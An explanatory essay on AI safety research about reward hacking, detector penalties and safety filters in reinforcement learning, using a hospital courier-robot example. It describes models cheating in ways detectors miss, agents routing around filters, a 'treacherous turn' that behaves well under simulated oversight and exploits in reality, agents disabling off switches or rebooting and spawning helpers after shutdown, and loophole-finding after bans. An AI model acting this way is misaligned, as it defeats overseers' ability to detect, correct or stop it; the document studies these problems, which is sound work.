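A penalty can also lead a model to cheat in ways the detector misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle in which the model returned both its answer and the code that checked it. Their detector caught every instance of one kind of cheating and none of the others. Without a penalty, the model cheated in the detectable way in most attempts. With a penalty, that kind of cheating disappeared, but the model cheated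 in another way in about 26 per cent of attempts. At the start of training with the penalty, it had cheated in only 4.7 per cent of attempts, counting all kinds. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the detector might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties would fail, so their result doesn't show how common such failures are. Penalties worked better in an earlier experiment with the same puzzle, *Countdown-Code* (2026), where the training process had access to the true reward or to whether an attempt had cheated. They kept cheating below 20 per cent while performance on the real task continued to improve. For one model, a larger penalty also reduced cheating on two other coding benchmarks, from 38 to 15 per cent and from 14 to 3 per cent. The two papers used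 different models and training, but the most likely reason for the different outcomes is the difference in their detectors' coverage.

### Penalise the attempt or discard it?

A developer can also drop flagged attempts from training, so the model learns nothing from them. This gives the model less reason to avoid the detector, but also less reason to avoid the harm. Suppose the hospital discarded every courier trip with a recorded collision. The remaining short-cut trips would still return 10 and the careful trips 6, so training would still favour the short cut. Discarding works best when the detector catches nearly every instance of the behaviour, because then few rewarded examples of it remain.

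Ward and colleagues compared the two approaches on six small tasks with a much smaller model. Both approaches nearly eliminated the cheating that the detector could recognise but left high rates of cheating that it couldn't.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared ways of using a detector to reduce reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the tests, and ran each set-up ten times. Without a detector, every run on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. With a simple penalty based on either a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still did. Discarding the attempts flagged by the judge was no better, and discarding those flagged by the probe still let some runs hack.

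Stronger penalties prevented more hacking, while light or infrequent ones didn't reduce it at all. But when the penalty rose with the detector's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct answer, 40 per cent of runs collapsed into giving wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also found that heavier penalties encouraged the model to adapt to the detector, so a developer can't simply choose the largest penalty.

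They then simulated detectors that made mistakes at random, to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. Simulated detectors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate before training. Random mistakes, like those of the courier's randomly faulty sensor, weaken the penalty but give the model no pattern to learn.

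The rewards help explain why the 90 per cent detector worked. An answer earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, so a cheating answer earned 3.5 before any penalty. A penalty of 3, applied nine times in ten, reduced this to 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35 per cent of the time and was wrongly penalised one time in ten, so it earned about 1.25 on average. By the same arithmetic, cheating would earn more than honest attempts if the detector's accuracy fell below about 83 per cent. At a success rate of 20 per cent, roughly where the model started on these problems, the two would earn the same on average even with the 90 per cent detector.

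So the developer can also make honest work earn more reward. When Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, so that the model started with a 49 per cent success rate, it hacked in only 60 per cent of runs, even without a detector. In the hospital, the equivalent would be to improve the careful route.

A detector can also guide training without affecting the reward. Ward and colleagues added two sets of new parameters to their model. Training on an unflagged attempt adjusted both sets, but training on a flagged attempt adjusted only one, which the researchers removed after training. Since the reward didn't depend on the detector, undetected cheating earned no more than detected cheating. On the number puzzle, removing those parameters brought cheating of every kind close to zero. When no loophole was available, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had at the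 start of training. On the intended task, the method often did worse than a penalty, and it can fail if undetected cheating has little in common with the detected kind.

### Where penalties reduced the cheating itself

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had much greater success with a penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests, minus c times a detector's score between 0 and 1. The detector's input was the model's internal activity while it wrote its code. They used a separate language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether passing solutions to held-out problems involved cheating, so the measure of success didn't depend on the detector.

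In one training set-up, with 16 runs at each penalty, the results were:

| c | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The reward explains most of this pattern. A cheating solution that passes the visible tests and gets the highest suspicion score earns 1 − c, while an honest failure earns 0. With c at 0.5, the cheating solution still earns 0.5. The coefficient has to exceed 1 to make honest failure the better result, just as the courier's had to exceed 57 to make the careful route better than the short cut. Across all the set-ups with c at 2 or 10, cheating fell from 82–91 per cent of passing solutions to 1–5 per cent. The share of attempts that honestly passed both the visible and hidden tests rose from 3–6 per cent to 16–17 per cent.

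A large coefficient did not prevent cheating by itself. With c at 10 and a detector that looked only at word patterns in the text, cheating returned to 46 per cent of passing solutions by step 240 of training. The detector based on internal activity, which was not used during that run, still recognised 96 per cent of the cheating. But another detector that read text, using the structure of the code and the values written into it, held cheating to 1.2 per cent over the same number of steps.

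The definition of cheating used to train the detector also mattered. Jiang and colleagues labelled every attempted shortcut as cheating, including those that failed to pass the tests. Detectors trained only on successful exploits often ranked failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work. A penalty based on such a detector would tend to miss failed attempts to cheat. The training experiments covered one model for at most 360 steps, so they don't show that the detector would remain reliable with a more capable model or longer training.

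Wong and colleagues also got better results when they flagged more attempts, used easier problems, and either switched to a more capable judge or discarded the attempts the probe flagged instead of penalising them. In a medical chat task, where the model could gain reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes cut such agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no detector, to the level seen in training without the loophole. When the task was writing short biographies, the improved judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68 per cent of cases in the data used to build it, but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during training.

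Detectors can also change as the behaviour changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to inspect attempts at intervals during training and write new penalties for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. The paper applied this to clinical counselling and creative writing, where the reward came from a model of human preferences. Training on that reward alone kept raising the score but eventually lowered performance on outside benchmarks. With the changing penalties, training could run longer and produced better results on those benchmarks.

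## What does an agent learn when its actions are blocked?

A safety filter blocks unsafe actions whether or not the reward discourages them. During training, it also changes the data the agent learns from. When the filter replaces the action the policy proposed, the resulting reward is for the replacement. Some learning algorithms respond to this mismatch by learning as if the filter didn't exist, while others learn ways around the filter.

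### A courier that can lose its filter

Suppose that at a junction outside the ward, the hospital's filter replaces the short cut with the careful route whenever the courier proposes it. The filter runs on a central computer and sends its corrections by radio. The courier can go straight to the junction or pass through the basement first, where it loses the radio link for the rest of the trip. The detour lowers its return by 1.

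| Plan | Return if there were no filter | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, propose the short cut | 10 | 6 |
| Go direct, propose the careful route | 6 | 6 |
| Go through the basement, take the short cut | 9 | 9 |

An algorithm that compares the actual returns will choose the basement, and the robot will collide on 10 per cent of its trips. An algorithm that learns the incorrect estimates in the middle column will go direct and propose the short cut every time. The filter will always replace the short cut with the careful route, so the robot will collide on 3 per cent of its trips instead of 10.

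### Modified-action Markov decision processes

Langlois and Everitt built a model for cases like this, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds P_A to the usual components of a Markov decision process, giving (S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ). P_S is the usual transition probability, and P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the policy is π. Without a filter, P_A(a | π, s) equals π(a | s). P_A can describe the rule that deletes forbidden actions and redistributes their probability, or a damaged motor that sometimes turns the wrong way. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before allowing it to act.

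Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that blocking can create. An adversarial state incentive favours policies that steer towards states where the filter interferes less, as in the example of the courier in the basement. An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that avoid triggering the filter at the current step, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects them. They cite an experiment by William Saunders and others in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter.

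### Four training objectives

An agent's incentives depend on what its learning algorithm calculates. Langlois and Everitt compared four objectives that all lead to the same policies in an ordinary Markov decision process but can lead to different ones when something modifies the agent's actions.

The simplest objective is reward maximisation, which means searching for the policy with the highest total reward in practice. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations of a policy and moving towards those that score well, without using any information about individual steps. This objective creates both incentives because it favours any behaviour that raises the actual total, including evading the filter.

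Most other algorithms estimate action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then continuing. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′. That includes actions the filter would block, and P_A does not appear in the equation. The solution is therefore the best policy for an environment with no filter, and neither incentive arises.

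Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action, which can be chosen in two ways. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy proposes. P_A is again absent, so virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action the environment received, so its predictions include the effects of the filter's later interventions. At the start of a trip, empirical Sarsa would predict 6 from going direct and 9 from the basement, and would choose the basement. But it chooses its current action by comparing the values of executed actions, as if its choice were certain to be executed. It therefore has the adversarial state incentive but not the adversarial policy incentive.

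Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions, in which a filter replaces the third action only if the policy always chooses it. The third action has the highest value as long as the policy sometimes chooses another action. Once the policy always chooses the third action, its value falls below that of the first.

Leike and colleagues had attributed such differences to whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following, or off-policy, meaning it can learn about a different one. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still ignores the filter.

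The proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa cover small problems in which the algorithm can store a separate value for every action in every state. They also require every action to be executed repeatedly in every state, which a strict filter prevents. If the filter never lets the courier take the short cut, Q-learning gets no data on it, and its estimate for the short cut stays at the initial value the programmer chose.

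### A supervisor that simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt tested the four objectives in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent ends up in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

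| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

The returns follow from the rewards:

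- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6
- Empirical Sarsa: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6
- Evolution strategies: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- Honest policy: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs, and none learned the honest one.

Q-learning estimates that its policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but the policy gets −2.6. The estimate doesn't correct itself because Q-learning records an aborted attempt as an abort, so the attempt doesn't change its estimate of the value of exploiting. During training, it also took a random action 10 per cent of the time, so about one time in 15 the simulated policy failed to exploit, and the real attempt could then go through and earn 3. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa started with the honest policy because of how they broke ties, then learned policies that earned less.

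Empirical Sarsa avoided reality because it predicted that the supervisor would abort the task there. Only evolution strategies learned to behave well in simulation and then exploit the flawed reward in reality, although they needed far more training data. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well under test so that it can do something else when the stakes are higher. They argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low returns, because these agents exploit the flaw openly, which lets the supervisor see that the reward needs fixing.

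A second test isolated the adversarial policy incentive. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, under a modification that made the actions it was least likely to choose the most likely to go through. Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always proposed the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies proposed the worst action about 65 per cent of the time and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, directly adjusts the probabilities of the actions it tries. It averaged −0.54 and behaved differently from all the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left its analysis to later work, so their theory doesn't settle how the widely used family of policy gradient methods responds to blocking.

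### The off switch and the whisky

This work builds on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, an operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and the robot earns nothing. A trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, although the owner would rather it carried boxes.

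Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

I(s) is the probability that the designers' rule calls for an interruption in state s, and π_INT is the policy the agent must follow during an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1 so that the agent can still try every action, then rises towards 1. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

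They proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa doesn't, though Sarsa can be fixed with a change that Langlois and Everitt later called virtual Sarsa. They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It was unclear whether policy gradient methods could easily be made safe.

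Leike and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where the agent has to cross a particular cell to reach its goal. Half the time, an interruption holds it there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by stepping on a button, but that requires a longer path. A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes an environment in which an agent does worse if it ignores changes to its actions. The agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to gold worth 50, but after drinking, 90 per cent of its actions are random. Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking appears to add 5 to the total reward. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, learned to drink the whisky. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update, which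 takes the random actions into account, learned to avoid it.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly simplified versions of both environments:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm learned to avoid damaging itself without also avoiding its off switch. An algorithm that takes modifications to its actions into account will avoid both, and one that ignores them won't learn to avoid either.

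The designer can sometimes escape this dilemma by choosing which action to record. In the off-switch test by Leike and colleagues, the interruption replaced a proposed move left with a move up. Rainbow ignored the switch only because Leike and colleagues changed their code to record the executed move. For the whisky, the designer can instead record the action before it is modified. The randomness then looks like part of the environment, and Q-learning can learn to avoid it. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state. It wouldn't work in Simulation-Oversight, where the outcome in reality depends on the policy's behavior in simulation. The designer also has to know about each modification beforehand to decide how to record it.

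Recording the courier's executed action preserves the estimate of 10 for the short cut, so the courier has no incentive to visit the basement. If the hospital recorded the proposed action instead, Q-learning would learn that going direct returns 6 whatever the courier proposes, and the courier would choose the basement for a return of 9.

### Policies that depend on the filter

If a hospital's courier robot doesn't learn from the filter that blocks its unsafe actions, it still proposes the short cut through the ward on every trip, so it is safe only while the filter works. If the hospital removes the filter after training, the robot will drive through the ward.

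*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By that definition, the reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it stays the same after training. Removing the filter changes the effects of the courier's proposals, but the policy can't adapt to that change without more training.

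In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues measured this dependence. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft, using different filters and ten random seeds for each set-up. They then tested each finished policy 100 times with its filter and 100 times without. These are the docking results for a policy gradient method, PPO, and a filter that switched to a backup controller when necessary:

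| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the agents became dependent on the filter, though less so with the penalty. Whether an individual agent became dependent varied with the random seed. On the pendulum, every policy in this comparison succeeded with or without the filter.

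An agent can also depend on a filter even if it succeeds almost as often without it. In two-dimensional docking with a different filter, agents trained without the penalty docked in 85 per cent of attempts with the filter on and 83 per cent with it off. But with it off, they broke the speed limits on about 155 steps per attempt, out of an average of 230. Agents trained with the penalty docked in 89 per cent of attempts with the filter off and broke the limits on about one step per attempt.

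The penalty helps because it separates proposals that would otherwise earn the same reward. If the hospital records the courier's proposals, the short cut and the careful route both return 6 when the robot goes direct. Even a tiny penalty for an intervention makes the careful route the better proposal, so this penalty is much easier to set than the collision penalty, which had to be above about 57. But it can be too large if the filter raises false alarms. If the filter intervened needlessly on one careful trip in five, a penalty above 30 would make parking better than taking the careful route. The penalty doesn't change the basement plan's return of 9, because the filter never intervenes there.

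Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results from agents trained without a filter but penalized for breaking a limit. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody. When training has to be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

### Replacement, projection and masking

The way a filter changes an action also affects what the agent learns. When a filter replaces unsafe actions with those of a backup controller, the training data includes actions that the policy didn't choose. Q-learning can learn from actions regardless of their source, but policy gradient methods such as PPO normally treat each recorded action as the current policy's choice and adjust its probability accordingly.

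Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one stops Q-learning from disabling its off switch, but it badly damaged PPO when Hamilton and colleagues tried it. On the pendulum, PPO's average return was 851 with the filter and 307 without it, while the other set-ups scored about 988. In two-dimensional docking with one of the backup filters, no agent docked. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, still scored about 985 on the pendulum with the same change. The researchers think PPO failed because frequent interventions near the safety limits kept it from exploring alternatives. PPO's false assumption that it chose the recorded actions may also have contributed.

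Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, as Dalal and colleagues' filter did, so different proposals can lead to the same action. If the courier's speed limit is 1 metre per second, proposals of 1.5 and 5 metres per second both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to lower the faster one. A penalty proportional to the correction provides that incentive. At 2 units of reward per metre per second of correction, the proposals would lose 1 and 8 units. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists earlier uses of this kind of penalty, along with constant penalties and penalties designed for a particular filter. Another option is to train the policy and filter together through a differentiable safety layer, but this requires further assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of the system.

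Hamilton and colleagues found that, in docking tests, agents trained with projection succeeded earlier in training, but those trained with replacement improved their returns faster and ended with better policies. The researchers suggest this is because replacement's backup controller steps in only at the last moment, which lets the agent collect more varied data.

Masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the agent always executes the action it proposes. But it learns nothing about the forbidden actions. Many policies give each action a positive weight and divide it by the total to get the action's probability. Suppose the half-trained courier's weights are 7 for the short cut, 2 for the careful route and 1 for parking. With the short cut masked, a simple policy gradient method leaves its weight at 7, multiplies the weight of the careful route by some factor and divides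 the weight of parking by the same factor. By the time the robot takes the careful route on 99 per cent of its trips, the weights are about 7, 14 and 0.14. If the hospital then removed the mask, the robot would take the short cut on about a third of its trips. In a neural network, where actions share parameters, the weight of the short cut could also drift up or down during training.

### Leaving the filter on

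Depending on a safety filter does no harm if the filter is reliable and stays in place. Oh and colleagues proved this for a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. If training starts inside that set, the agent never leaves it. Algorithms that would converge without the filter still converge, and the finished policy, run through the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy. In tests on simulated robots, their filtered agents broke no safety limits during training and matched or outperformed agents trained without a filter.

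A policy can even benefit from relying on a filter. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents controlling simulated machines chose both a command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Removing the filter and its penalty reduced the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart balancing a pole. The filter seems to have allowed the agents to wait longer safely, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the penalty. In another pendulum test, with the waiting time fixed, the filter intervened at 80.6 per cent of steps, so the policy contributed little to controlling the machine.

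Oh and colleagues' guarantee covers only the long run. Earlier studies found that policies that don't account for the filter can keep proposing unsafe actions, and the machine can oscillate between those actions and the filter's corrections. The guarantee also requires a filter that blocks no more than necessary, which is hard to build. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing one term from a learned filter's training left the filter effective but too restrictive, and the agent controlled its machine less well.

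The guarantee would be of little use for the courier. If any collision counts as a failure, a perfect filter would leave the robot parked. The theorem also assumes that the filter stays the same whatever the agent does. A filter that the courier can lose in the basement violates this assumption, and training with it would still favour the detour, by 9 to 6.

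## Why does forbidding one strategy lead to a similar one?

Suppose the hospital forbids its courier robot to enter the ward by the main door, but the ward also has a side door. The side-door route takes slightly longer, so its return is 9.8 instead of 10, and the chance of a collision is still 0.10. The careful route returns only 6. If the learning algorithm responds to the ban at all, the robot will learn to use the side door, and the hospital will still have an average of ten collisions per 100 trips.

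The side door is the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the permitted strategy most like the forbidden one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, argues that designers should expect this problem when they try to get rid of bad behaviour by excluding particular examples of it. The argument has four premises:

1. The ban leaves the objective alone, so the forbidden plan would still score highest if the agent could use it.
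2. Similar plans score nearly as well, because they share whatever made the forbidden plan profitable.
3. The ban covers only what its author described.
4. The agent's search is good enough to find a profitable plan outside that description.

Training favours the permitted plan with the highest score, whether or not it resembles the forbidden one. The two are often alike because they score well for the same reason. In the ward example, both doors lead to the same short corridor, and taking that corridor saves the time. If the ward had only one door, the careful route would be the best remaining policy and the ban would work.

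A penalty for using the main door has the same weakness. Once it exceeds 0.2 per trip, the side door is the better choice, and raising the penalty to 1,000 still leaves the side door with a return of 9.8. The penalty lowers the scores only of plans that use the main door, so all other plans keep their scores and their ranking relative to each other.

### An AI told to produce happiness

Arbital's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a state of the brain. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Its programmers then make it more capable, which gives it new options. Each time they notice it planning something terrible, they add a penalty.

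| What the AI plans | What the programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving people heroin |
| Give people cocaine | The AI giving people any drug on the prohibited list |
| Invent a drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to give people heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to give people heroin | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will |
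| Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

The AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Later it becomes so capable that the programmers can no longer change it against its will. It then finds that it can alter people's brains to make them produce huge amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies. None of the penalties covers this, because the AI doesn't give anyone a drug.

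The programmers also have to avoid banning too much. They must word the rule against drugging people against their will so that the AI doesn't try to shut down the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

The story assumes that a new harmful option appears after each patch, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The article predicts this pattern under three conditions. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other search that can find a plan similar to the blocked one. The setting must be too complicated for the designers to check all the similar plans, and the AI must lack an exact definition of what the designers value.

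Some games lack one of the conditions for this problem. In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is strategically equivalent to it. Nobody can check every position in chess, but programmers don't need an endless series of patches against bad moves because a chess program has an exact definition of winning.

In a comment on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a system built to maximise something, with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, "looks totally doomed". But he doubted that anyone would build one. He took the problem as a reason to abandon explicitly defined goals, and expected reasonable people to work on better designs instead of patching a hopeless one. The article's author suggested that they might disagree over whether advanced AIs will search a rich set of options for the one that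 scores highest on some measure. Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind even if the finished agent has no explicit goal, so the argument can apply to training. Developers still use ad hoc penalties, as in the experiments that penalised language models for detected cheating.

### Why some problems resist patching

The companion article *Patch resistant* calls a problem "patch resistant" if most simple fixes will move it somewhere else. Someone who uses the term expects naive solutions to fail, but isn't claiming that the problem is unsolvable.

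One reason is that the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal. Staying switched on is an example, since an AI that has been shut down can't do its task. Suppose the programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it. They then subtract a million points for deleting or disabling the function, so the AI lets the shutdown finish and reboots itself. They also subtract a million points for running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a second agent to carry on its work while it is off. Each penalty, however large, covers only one way of continuing the task.

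The other reason is that the designers want something complicated but have described something simple, as in the happiness story. Human values have many independent parts, so correcting one mistake in the description doesn't correct the others, and the plan that scores highest under the new description can be just as bad.

*Patch resistant* compares this to an old problem in AI research. A ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglar, unless a recent earthquake could have set it off. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Bayesian networks, which represent causes and their probabilities, don't need those special cases. The comparison suggests that needing many patches can be a sign of the wrong representation, and that a better one may exist. It doesn't show that anyone will find a similarly compact description of human values.

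### Do agents find the next loophole?

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested repeated patching. They trained a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write plans that scored well under simulated rules. In 32 of the simulations, the rules were real regulations without the amendments that later closed loopholes in them. A second language model worked out the consequences of each plan and scored them. After each round of training, the system turned every successful exploit into a written ban and added it to the model's instructions. Any later plan that broke a ban earned zero reward in training.

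The model kept finding loopholes. On average, its plans exploited 61 per cent of the weaknesses that the real amendments had closed. Without learning from the rewards, the same model found only 43 per cent, given the same growing list of bans and the same number of attempts. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of the historical ones.

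In a longer test of five simulations, the list of loopholes was still growing after 100 rounds. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, the model adapted its plans to the wording of the new bans but kept the underlying exploit. Liu and colleagues think this happened because many of the bans addressed how an exploit affected the score without addressing its mechanism.

The researchers chose regulations in which people had already found loopholes, so the results don't show how common loopholes are in other rules. The outcomes were simulated, and a language model judged which plans matched which amendments, though its judgements agreed with human ones in 93 of 100 cases. The patches may also have helped, since the best scores in the long test mostly came early and some of the later exploits scored poorly.

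People respond to laws in a similar way. Arbital notes that when a law blocks a profitable practice, the replacement is often one that barely complies, though it also says that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. American drug regulation has followed this pattern. Makers of brand-name drugs could once use patent disputes to delay a generic competitor for several 30-month periods, until a 2003 law limited them to one. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that paying a competitor to delay its product could break competition law. Bills to stop companies moving patients to slightly altered products still hadn't passed in 2026. The model trained by Liu and colleagues found these loopholes in roughly the same order, though they don't claim it always would.

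*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts, describes game-playing agents that also moved from one exploit to another. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised agents for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to push ramps through the new outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them, and the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damage let enemy shields recover so that they could damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, agents ran outside the area where they had control, and the game's own software took over and fought for them.

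These cases support the claim that search finds whatever flaws remain. They are weaker evidence that the next strategy will resemble the last one, since surfing on a box has little in common with running away behind a wall. *Trial without Error* (2017) gives a closer example, explaining that an agent playing Road Runner may learn a new version of an exploit that a filter blocks.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, in ordinary use, often responded to a restriction by looking for another way to reach the same goal, where earlier models had stopped. The restrictions were instructions and limits on the model's computing environment, not bans or penalties applied in training, so the report is evidence of persistence but doesn't show how training responds to an added ban or penalty.

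OpenAI used the incidents to build new tests and safeguards. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the report, says this can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. But it compares repeatedly patching the latest symptom to sitting on a time bomb.

### When a ban is enough

A prohibition can work if it covers the whole class of harmful strategies. The hospital could penalise collisions instead of doors. With a penalty coefficient of 110, the robot's return is −1 through the main door, −1.2 through the side door and 2.7 by the careful route. The penalty applies at any door the robot might find, as long as the sensor records the collisions. A ban on entering the ward would also cover both doors, but it would stop the robot delivering medicines to the patients inside.

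One of the cases collected by Dharna and colleagues needed only a simple fix. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in the first town watching animated flowers and water, which kept producing screens that counted as new. The developer raised the threshold for how much a screen had to differ from earlier ones, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The new threshold excluded all the small animations, so the agent couldn't switch from watching the flowers to watching the water.

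A narrow ban can also work if a safe plan scores nearly as well as the forbidden one. If the hospital improved the careful route until it returned 9.9, banning the main door would be enough, because the side door returns only 9.8.

A limited search can also protect the hospital, but only for a while. Suppose the robot tries the side door by chance once in 10,000 trips on average. After 1,000 training trips, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it has never tried the door. After 50,000, that chance is below 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues limited their model's search by making its outputs less varied. In three simulations, this cut the share of historical loopholes the model found from 70 to 57 per cent, but it also reduced the exploration that training depends on.

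*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that learn to write code from automatic tests. Checking the tests before training isn't enough, because some flaws appear only after tens of training updates. The paper proposes repairing the tests during training whenever the model exploits them, without penalising the attempt that revealed the flaw. Unlike a ban, a repair changes what earns reward, so the old exploit no longer does. The repair must also cover similar exploits, or the model can switch to one of them.

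### Learning a general rule from patches

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and after the next ban it breaks a red one. Armstrong proposed that an AI could treat such bans as examples of a more general rule, so that the robot would learn to stop breaking vases altogether. Even the first ban requires some learning, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any place and any light.

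He hoped that enough patches of different kinds would let an AI work out restrictions nobody had written, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He left open whether this was possible, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

Several rules can fit the same patches. If the hospital bans the main door and then the side door, the robot could infer that it should keep out of the ward or avoid automatic doors. Only the first rule would stop it from entering through a manual fire door. Learning methods that prefer simple rules would help with the vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But "don't let the designers see a broken vase" is also fairly simple, and a robot could follow it by hiding the pieces.

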